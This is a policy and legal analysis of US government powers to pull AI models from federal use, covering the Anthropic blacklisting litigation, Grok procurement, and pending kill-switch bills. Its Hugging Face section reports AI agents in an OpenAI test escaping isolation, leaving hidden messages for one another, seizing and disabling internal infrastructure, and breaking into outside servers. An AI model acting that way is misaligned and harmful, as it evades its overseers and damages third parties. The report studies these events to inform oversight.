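About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude to write code. They moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini while testing xAI's Grok. A Treasury spokesman said the migration "has proceeded easily", which is plausible because engineers can check code from a new model much as they checked code from the old one.

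Staff at Health and Human Services could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, but a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employee told NOTUS that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been by far the most useful of the AI tools there. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, citing Stat, reported that the FDA had originally based Elsa, a tool meant to speed up reviews of new products, on Claude. Such a tool would need testing with a new model before reviewers could rely on it, even if the technical switch were quick. NASA appeared to be in a worse position, since FedScoop could not confirm that two of its chatbots had another model to move to.

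No agency appears to have published a comparison of its work before and after the change. Most of the known uses were office tasks such as drafting, summarizing and coding, which people could still do without AI, though more slowly. The personnel office said it had only begun to introduce Claude and expected no effect on its functions. The experience is therefore weak evidence of how an agency would manage if a model handled urgent decisions or ran a public service.

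### Claude inside other companies' products

Many agencies reached Claude through another company. Anthropic partnered with the software company Palantir and the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google, partly to sell to agencies while it sought its own FedRAMP authorization. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity operations center through a product from Andesite AI, which got the model from Amazon. The department would have had to go through Andesite to remove Claude from the center, and a firewall block on Anthropic's addresses might have missed this use.

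Agencies' AI use case inventories were incomplete. The Treasury's did not mention Claude, although its engineers were using it. State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving an FDA contract, according to Lin's order.

Contractors did not know how much they had to do to comply. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Claude. Government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner told The Hill that an agency might have to end a subcontract and find a new company, at a cost not included in the original bid. Another lawyer, Chris Griesedieck, said contractors might agree to a change but ask the government to pay for it. A CISA directive would not change the contract,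 so the parties would still have to settle who pays.

The removal was hardest at the Pentagon. Its chief information officer told components to take Anthropic's products off all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Anthropic had supplied a fixed copy of a model for these systems and could not then read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so only the department and its contractors could remove it. Counting from March 5, the 180 days would have ended on September 1, but the first court ruling interrupted the process. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), suggests that the Pentagon was still removing Claude in late September.

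### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin barred the defendant agencies from carrying out Trump's order and barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) took effect seven days later. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and agencies could still take any lawful step that was open to them before February 27.

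Agencies restored access fairly quickly. GSA withdrew its announcement and said it would again offer Anthropic's models in its own chatbot, its services for other agencies and its purchasing catalog. By April 6, federal workers were hearing that they could log back in to Claude for Government (Swift, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, 2026). The Pentagon told the court that it would keep moving to other providers (MLex, *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation*, 2026).

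In her final judgment on August 27, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company notice and a hearing. The government had not shown any urgency that would excuse acting before providing them.

The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. Its justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The department later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The department also conceded procedural errors in the section 3252 designation.

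Lin ruled separately on the civilian agencies under section 558 of title 5, which bars agencies from issuing orders or imposing sanctions without legal authority. The agencies argued that they had merely chosen among optional AI products, and called this "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected the argument because they had said at the time that they were carrying out Trump's directive. She found that eight civilian agencies had violated the section: Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

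Anthropic lost the section 558 claim against five other agencies: Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lin found too little evidence that they had made a final decision. Health and Human Services had acted faster than almost any other agency, but it had described its shutdown as temporary. The distinction between temporary and final action could help CISA, because an order to suspend a model while agencies investigate is easier to present as an interim step than an order to stop using it permanently. But making an order temporary would not cure an unlawful motive, and the same five agencies still lost on the constitutional claims.

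Anthropic also argued that a president lacks the power to tell agencies to stop using a product, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully. An order that gave a documented security reason and offered the company a prompt hearing would therefore be much easier to defend in court than Trump's post was.

### The appeals court in Washington

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of AI technology during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

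On September 25, in case No. 26-1049, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. It also rejected the free speech and due process claims (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

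The case depended on how to read the definition of a supply chain risk. Section 4713 refers to a person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that these words described hostile acts and did not cover a US company that openly insisted on contract terms. The majority held that to "manipulate" could simply mean to arrange or control something skillfully, so Anthropic's motive did not matter.

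Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list, together with the law's history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and thought it did not cover honest enforcement of contractual restrictions. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes both opinions.

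Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of the list, since the other verbs describe things a supplier would do to a customer in secret. But the majority had a practical point that when a military system depends on a model that refuses certain tasks, a refusal can disrupt an operation even if the vendor announced it in advance. The Pentagon could also have dealt with that problem by buying a different model, which no court tried to prevent.

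Both rulings remained in effect in the fall because they concerned different statutes. The Pentagon could exclude Claude under section 4713, while Lin's judgment still protected Anthropic from the order to civilian agencies. Civilian agency heads can also use section 4713, so the majority's broad definition could help one of them exclude an AI vendor over its usage restrictions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

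### Claude's return to civilian agencies

The government was divided over Anthropic well before the final rulings. In April, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to news reports cited by Lin. In September, Michael said the Pentagon's designation still stood, shortly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

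On October 27, GSA and Anthropic announced a new agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. Weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. If agencies had to drop Claude again, they would have far more work to move than they did in February.

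GSA has meanwhile pursued the Pentagon's original demand through contracts. In March, it proposed a clause that would allow the government to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It later revised the proposal, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections in August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). One objection was to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

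### When the vendor switched off its own models

A second episode that summer showed a faster way to withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The company presumably could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough.

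This reason resembled a security incident more than the February dispute did. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Newsday. Anthropic later made Fable 5 widely available again, but restored Mythos 5 only to selected US organizations that the government had approved.

The vendor cut off access to the two models itself, so nobody had to search agencies' systems for them or wait for each agency to switch them off. Private customers lost access too. CISA cannot order a vendor to cut off access, but the Commerce Department's order led to it. This step would not work for models already running on systems outside the vendor's control, such as the copies the Pentagon was still removing.

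## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a cybersecurity test and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass it. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. CISA had no power to give orders to either company, because the agents ran on OpenAI's research computers and the systems they entered belonged to Hugging Face.

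### How the companies found out

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. In May, agents that were supposed to be isolated started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Some agents also reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after Artifactory had failed, OpenAI found that agents had taken it over and switched it off. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

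OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. More than 700 agents took part, according to a review by the research nonprofit METR (summarized in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. The two companies compared stolen credentials on July 20 and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation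 told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

The agents also used an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal, and an account at a file storage service that OpenAI does not name. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that, by July 30, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents accessed four public services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

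Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the public knew of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on frontier (most advanced) models would have required them to alert even a government body.

### What CISA could have ordered

The Hugging Face breach could have counted as a substantial threat to an agency if the agency's staff had accounts on the site or ran models downloaded from it. The statute does not specify who or what gains unauthorized access, so it would not have mattered that the intruder was a program.

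| Date in July 2026 | What happened | What CISA could have ordered agencies to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents reach the internet and find exposed login details | Nothing, because nobody had recognized the threat |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing, unless someone privately warned CISA |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach | Change Hugging Face credentials, stop new downloads, quarantine recent ones, and block connections where necessary |
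| 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems | Nothing further, because OpenAI had not yet seen the connection |
| 20 | The companies connect the two incidents | Search logs for traffic from OpenAI's research systems, if the companies shared the details |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public | Search for published indicators of compromise, and patch or isolate their own copies of Artifactory |
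| 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the models involved | Report results, so that CISA could narrow or close the order |

The quarantine would have been a precaution, because on July 16 an agency could not tell whether the agents had tampered with a model it had just downloaded. OpenAI later reported that the agents had altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change, but that the change never reached a release. The quarantine might therefore have proved unnecessary, like the disconnection of some SolarWinds versions in 2020. But it would have disrupted agencies less than that disconnection did, since they could have kept using models they had downloaded before the break-in.

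An order about Artifactory would have been the most conventional. CISA could have named the product and set a deadline, as it did for Cisco's firewalls. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product, and any agency that ran it might have been exposed. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, and later helped the company check patches for others.

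None of these orders would have stopped the attack, which was over before Hugging Face announced it. The agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. CISA's fastest directives give agencies about a day to act. If AI agents attacked a federal agency at that speed, the agency would have to rely on its own defenses, though a directive could help other agencies prepare.

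CISA also could not have reached the agents through OpenAI's government business. Agencies use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's research computers did not serve them, so the emergency power did not cover those computers. CISA could have told agencies to disconnect from OpenAI's products, but this would not have stopped the agents. Such an order would also have been hard to defend as the least intrusive means. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sold to the public, but the agents used it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's report found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal settings, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. OpenAI ran that test itself, and it covers only the settings the company chose.

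Blocking AI services could also have hampered the investigation. Hugging Face analyzed the attackers' code with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own machines without safety restrictions. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready, partly because a hosted model's safeguards might block the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An order to quarantine models would need an exception for incident responders.

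Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it needed several days even though it owned the computers and knew what it was looking for. It began containment on July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything using the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on July 25, then found one more version from the family and shut that down on July 29.

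### What the government did

CISA does not appear to have issued a directive about the incident, and there is no public sign that FedRAMP sent cloud providers an emergency message about it. According to MeriTalk, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman warned that companies that cannot respond to AI-driven threats "at machine speed" should not sell to the government. FedRAMP's shortest deadline for answering an emergency message is 12 hours, about as long as the agents took to spread through Hugging Face.

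The White House relied on agreements with the companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, but signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives on September 29. The accord is voluntary. In October, the White House presented a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

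States used legal powers sooner. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company two days before it published its report. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A subpoena can force a private company to hand over information that CISA could only request, but the process takes weeks.

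### Could agents break into a federal agency?

In August, former officials and security specialists at two security conferences in Las Vegas told Nextgov/FCW that a federal agency could suffer an accidental breach of the same kind (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026). They pointed to agencies' old networks, poorly separated systems, and heavy reliance on contractors. Michael Leland of the browser company Island thought civilian agencies without national security work were "very much at risk" because they had never had to build strong defenses.

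Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, thought an incident could begin with an agency's own authorized security testing, if an AI agent strayed from the system it was supposed to test. CISA's authority would be clear in that case, because the agent would be running on an agency's system and CISA could tell the agency to stop it. Leslie Nielsen of the security company Mimecast worried about contractors. A contractor may keep its federal and commercial systems apart, but the same employees often use both, so an intruder in one could reach the other. CISA could act on the federal system through the agency, but it could not act on the commercial one.

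Nielsen expected another such incident. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10". She gave no time frame or calculation, so the number is best read as a strong opinion. Most of the people interviewed work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

The disagreement was mainly about how new the threat is. Most of those interviewed rejected the idea that agents had made existing defenses obsolete, because the attack had used familiar steps such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said such an attack would not play out very differently from one by a person or a script. David Weston of Microsoft doubted that the government was a fundamentally different target from anyone else. If they are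 right, CISA's usual instructions would still work against an agent, though agencies would have less time to carry them out.

Cris Thomas, of the software security company Semgrep, objected to the claim that the AI "went rogue". He told Infosecurity Magazine that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the first warnings. OpenAI's timeline largely supports him. It also suggests that the best opportunities to prevent the attack came in June and early July, inside OpenAI, which CISA does not oversee.

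The experts' warning became more plausible in September, when, according to Lau and colleagues, AI companies disclosed more cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. If any of those sites belonged to a civilian agency, CISA could have ordered the agency to investigate and repair it, but could not have ordered the company to stop its test.

### The October guidance

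On October 16, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department center for AI standards published joint guidance for AI developers on testing agents safely. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is the government's most detailed security advice on test environments for agents, but that it is voluntary. By then, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations or websites. Many researchers at AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer.

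Several recommendations address mistakes OpenAI made. The guidance recommends that testers look for hidden communication between agents and for ways agents could keep their access. In July, OpenAI's responders had closed the first message board, but the company's incident leaders had not recognized what it was. The guidance also calls for written policies on when to shut down a test or model, and for executives to decide on pausing and restarting after hearing the risks. OpenAI had left the June decision to staff on call.

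The agencies also warned developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies did almost exactly this, because agents produce more data than people can read. Following the advice would therefore require companies to pay for more human review or stricter technical limits.

A directive would have set deadlines and required reports, but with guidance CISA has no regular way to learn who has followed it. Companies still have some reason to comply, because another escape would be harder to excuse after the advice was published, and a court or state attorney general could use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

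### Emergency orders to pipeline companies

The government can issue emergency security orders to private companies in some other industries. On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and the company shut down its pipeline for several days. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which, like CISA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, had given pipeline operators only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines.

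On May 28, TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive to operators of critical pipelines. It required them to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any time, and report gaps in their defenses within 30 days. A second directive in July required them to adopt specific protections against ransomware and other attacks, prepare a recovery plan, and review the design of their networks.

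Under section 114(l)(2) of title 49, TSA's administrator can issue a directive without the usual public notice and comment when it is needed immediately to protect transportation security. A board of senior officials from several departments reviews the directive, which expires after 90 days unless the board ratifies it. CISA's emergency directives have no comparable outside review or fixed time limit, though they bind only other parts of the government.

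A similar reporting rule might have helped more in July 2026 than a power to shut models down. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. If the pipeline rule had applied to AI developers and had treated an agent as an intruder, CISA would have received a report by July 6, five days before the Hugging Face break-in began. CISA would still have needed to recognize the incident's importance, which OpenAI's staff did not.

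TSA took three weeks to issue its first pipeline directive, even though it already had the power to do so, and Colonial had closed the pipeline without being told to. Operators complained that the second directive's detailed instructions did not suit the equipment that controls pipelines. In July 2022, TSA replaced many of those instructions with required results and let companies choose how to achieve them. A regulator that wrote detailed emergency instructions for AI laboratories could run into the same problem, because the laboratories know their systems much better than the regulator does.

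### Bills that would cover AI developers

As of early December 2026, Congress had not given any federal body a general power to order an AI developer to stop a model. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to an unreleased research model.

Three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security.

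| Bill | Power over developers | Limits in a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Lieu and Moran) | Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a model | Someone must first notice the problem and report it |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, and licensed outside organizations would assess developers | The July version set a very high threshold for catastrophic risk |
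| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval for release would not cover a model kept for research |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary could halt models in an emergency, and government evaluators would work inside companies | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The kill switch bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, is closest to CISA's existing work. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. A company unable to shut down its model could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill also provides for incident reports, the preservation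 of records and milder steps before a full shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

OpenAI could already switch off its agents in July but did not realize it needed to. The bill's reporting rules might therefore have made more difference than the switch, if they covered companies' internal tests as well as models in public use.

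The FRONTIER Act might not have covered the attack. The July text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. No known harm from the Hugging Face breach comes near those figures, though a regulator could argue that the agents might have done far worse. The bill also gave outside assessors up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary for an emergency order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about that long. Trahan revised the bill in November and added a category of risk from AI that builds more powerful AI.

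The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what happened in July. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three Commerce bills and see the 18-month wait as its biggest problem, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

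Earlier proposals drew the most criticism for overriding state laws. Roll Call (2026) reported that a June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a similar override. None of the three Commerce bills would now override stronger state laws. This addresses the criticism, but companies could face conflicting emergency orders if states also create shutdown powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed such a power in November.

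An official who can halt a model could also misuse that power. The government's campaign against Anthropic, which a court found to be retaliation for public criticism, shows this risk is real. A halt would also affect private customers who had nothing to do with the incident. A law could reduce both risks by requiring written reasons, a short time limit and quick court review. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process.

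Congress has made slow progress on AI legislation. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill, but senators did not expect any AI bill to advance in the Senate soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

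Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 Senate seats. That is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, so a bill will need some Republican support. The SAFE AI Act and the Kill Switch Act each have one Republican sponsor in the House. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

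## Grok in federal agencies and AI misbehavior without an intruder

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the start of 2026, it produced sexualized images of women and children at users' request. Nobody is known to have hacked it on either occasion. Federal agencies were buying access to Grok during the same period, and advocacy groups asked OMB three times to stop federal use of it. OMB does not appear to have answered publicly.

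CISA could not have applied an emergency directive to OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack because they ran on a private company's computers. CISA can direct many of the agencies that could buy Grok, but emergency directives exist to counter threats to information security, and offensive output from a working AI model may not qualify as one.

### How agencies came to buy Grok

xAI won a Pentagon contract within days of the antisemitic posts. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported on July 15 that the company would develop AI for national security work alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 23, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

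The nonprofit Public Citizen (2025) and 31 other groups wrote to OMB on August 28 that Grok could not meet that standard. They cited the July posts, Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, its statements questioning the Holocaust death toll, and nonconsensual sexual images. The groups thus warned OMB about such images four months before they became a scandal.

GSA went ahead anyway and announced an agreement on September 25 that lets agencies use Grok until March 2027 for 42 cents per agency, with xAI engineers to help them adopt it (GSA, 2025). A GSA official said the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*.

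The groups wrote again on October 29, in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). They asked the government to publish its tests, citing Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When a senator confronted Kratsios with examples of Grok's antisemitism, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The groups called this an official acknowledgment that Grok violated the order. Kratsios did not go that far, since he was commenting on the examples and did not say whether the version sold to agencies broke the rules. But his answer made it harder to justify keeping the tests private.

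In December, Grok was producing nonconsensual sexual images, at one point about one a minute, according to an estimate by the detection company Copyleaks. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), the coalition's third letter, cites a Washington Post report of that estimate. In January, Musk said xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers. On February 2, 30 groups asked OMB to suspend Grok immediately and investigate how agencies had come to buy it. Public Citizen told Decrypt that OMB had not replied to either earlier letter by then.

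Some GSA staff shared the groups' concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes an internal report by a GSA team, which found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely for safety reasons. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency evaluates models rigorously and had followed its procedures.

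If the newspaper's account is right, GSA thought Grok too risky for its own test platform but offered it to every agency. The two assessments may be consistent, because a model can pass a test with added safeguards and fail it without them. Agencies deciding whether to buy Grok would have needed to know which safeguards the testers had used.

### How much agencies use it

Few civilian agencies took up the offer at first. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) counted more than 400 uses that named a vendor in the 2025 AI use case inventories. Only three involved Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's technology, including Microsoft Copilot. The three were limited tests or pilots at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. A separate part of the inventory showed that staff at the Office of Personnel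 Management and at Health and Human Services used Grok for first drafts and social media posts.

These figures are rough because agencies often left the name of the AI service blank, but they suggest that a sudden order to disconnect Grok in early 2026 would have interrupted little civilian work. The reports of antisemitic posts and sexual images involved public use of Grok, and there appears to be no public account of similar output in an agency's work.

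Grok's role has since grown. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses about 29,000 government websites to answer the public's questions. GSA runs the site, which uses Grok and Google's Gemini (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The Pentagon has also added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Senators questioned the Pentagon's plans in February and March, but CISA's directives do not cover the Pentagon's systems.

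In July 2026, Public Citizen filed a Freedom of Information Act request for OMB's final decisions on Grok, including any sent to CISA. To the group's knowledge, OMB had not released any such decision (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). CISA does not appear to have issued a directive about Grok.

### Two readings of the statute

Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code defines information security as protecting information from "unauthorized" acts, such as disclosure or destruction, to keep it accurate, confidential and available. Under the same section, an event is an "incident" if it endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or if it violates or imminently threatens to violate "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

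A broad reading of CISA's power starts from the second definition. CISA can issue an emergency directive in response to an incident, and an AI system that causes an agency to break the law seems to create an incident. Creating sexual images of children is a crime, so if a model did so on a federal system, that would meet the definition even if nobody had broken in.

The weak point in this argument is its broad reading of "law", which appears in a list with security policies and acceptable use policies. A court could limit the word to laws about information security. Otherwise, any violation of law by an agency, such as paying a supplier late, would count as a cybersecurity incident.

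Even if "law" means any law, an incident alone does not justify a directive. Section 3553(h)(1) also requires a "substantial threat to the information security of an agency", and the definition of information security covers only unauthorized acts. The broad reading could still matter for reporting because it widens what counts as an incident, and CISA can require agencies to report security incidents that would not justify an emergency directive.

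The definition's reference to acceptable use policies, which usually govern staff, fits some AI problems well. Reuters reported that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency told Homeland Security officials to use Grok before their department had approved it. If staff entered sensitive information into Grok, they might have violated the department's policy and disclosed the information without authorization. CISA could order agencies to block such a tool even if its answers were good.

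The narrow reading relies on subsection (h)(4), which limits directives to countering those unauthorized acts and "identified information security risks". On this reading, CISA cannot act against a model that does only what its agency has permitted, however bad the results.

Even under the narrow reading, which is probably correct, the U.S. Code does not require an outside attacker. An employee who uses a valid password to delete files she was told to keep has destroyed them without authorization, and an AI agent could do the same. CISA also does not have to wait for damage, because a weakness that would let someone extract an agency's files is a security risk before anyone exploits it.

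It is harder to decide what an AI agent is authorized to do. Agencies may run an agent under an account with much wider permissions than its task requires. Everything the system let the agent do was authorized if the test is the account's technical permissions. But if the test is the agency's instructions, even an agent with an administrator's account acts without authorization when it goes beyond its task.

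An AI agent's instructions seem a better test of its authority than a purely technical test. The statute describes integrity as guarding against "improper" changes or destruction, and a purely technical test would exclude much ordinary misconduct by insiders. But instructions to AI agents can be vague, so an agency that has written down what its agent may do would find it easier to show that the agent exceeded its authority.

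CISA could not avoid these limits by issuing a binding operational directive, which must also address an "information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". Such a directive can carry out OMB's policies, but only those on information security. OMB's main AI memorandum cites other laws as the basis for its safety rules, including the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. CISA therefore probably could not use a binding operational directive to enforce OMB's AI rules.

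Grok's most publicized failures were poor grounds for a directive, but less publicized weaknesses might have justified one. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The newspaper also reported that the NSA, in a classified review in November 2024, found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with some other models. Senator Warren's office noted in a letter to the Pentagon that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google.

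CISA could have treated these as security risks and restricted Grok on systems with sensitive information. But it would have had to show a substantial threat, which would have been difficult while agencies used Grok so little. A court might also have asked whether security was the real reason. The Pentagon's changing explanations weakened its case against Anthropic, and an order that cited data poisoning after a public outcry over images could face similar doubts.

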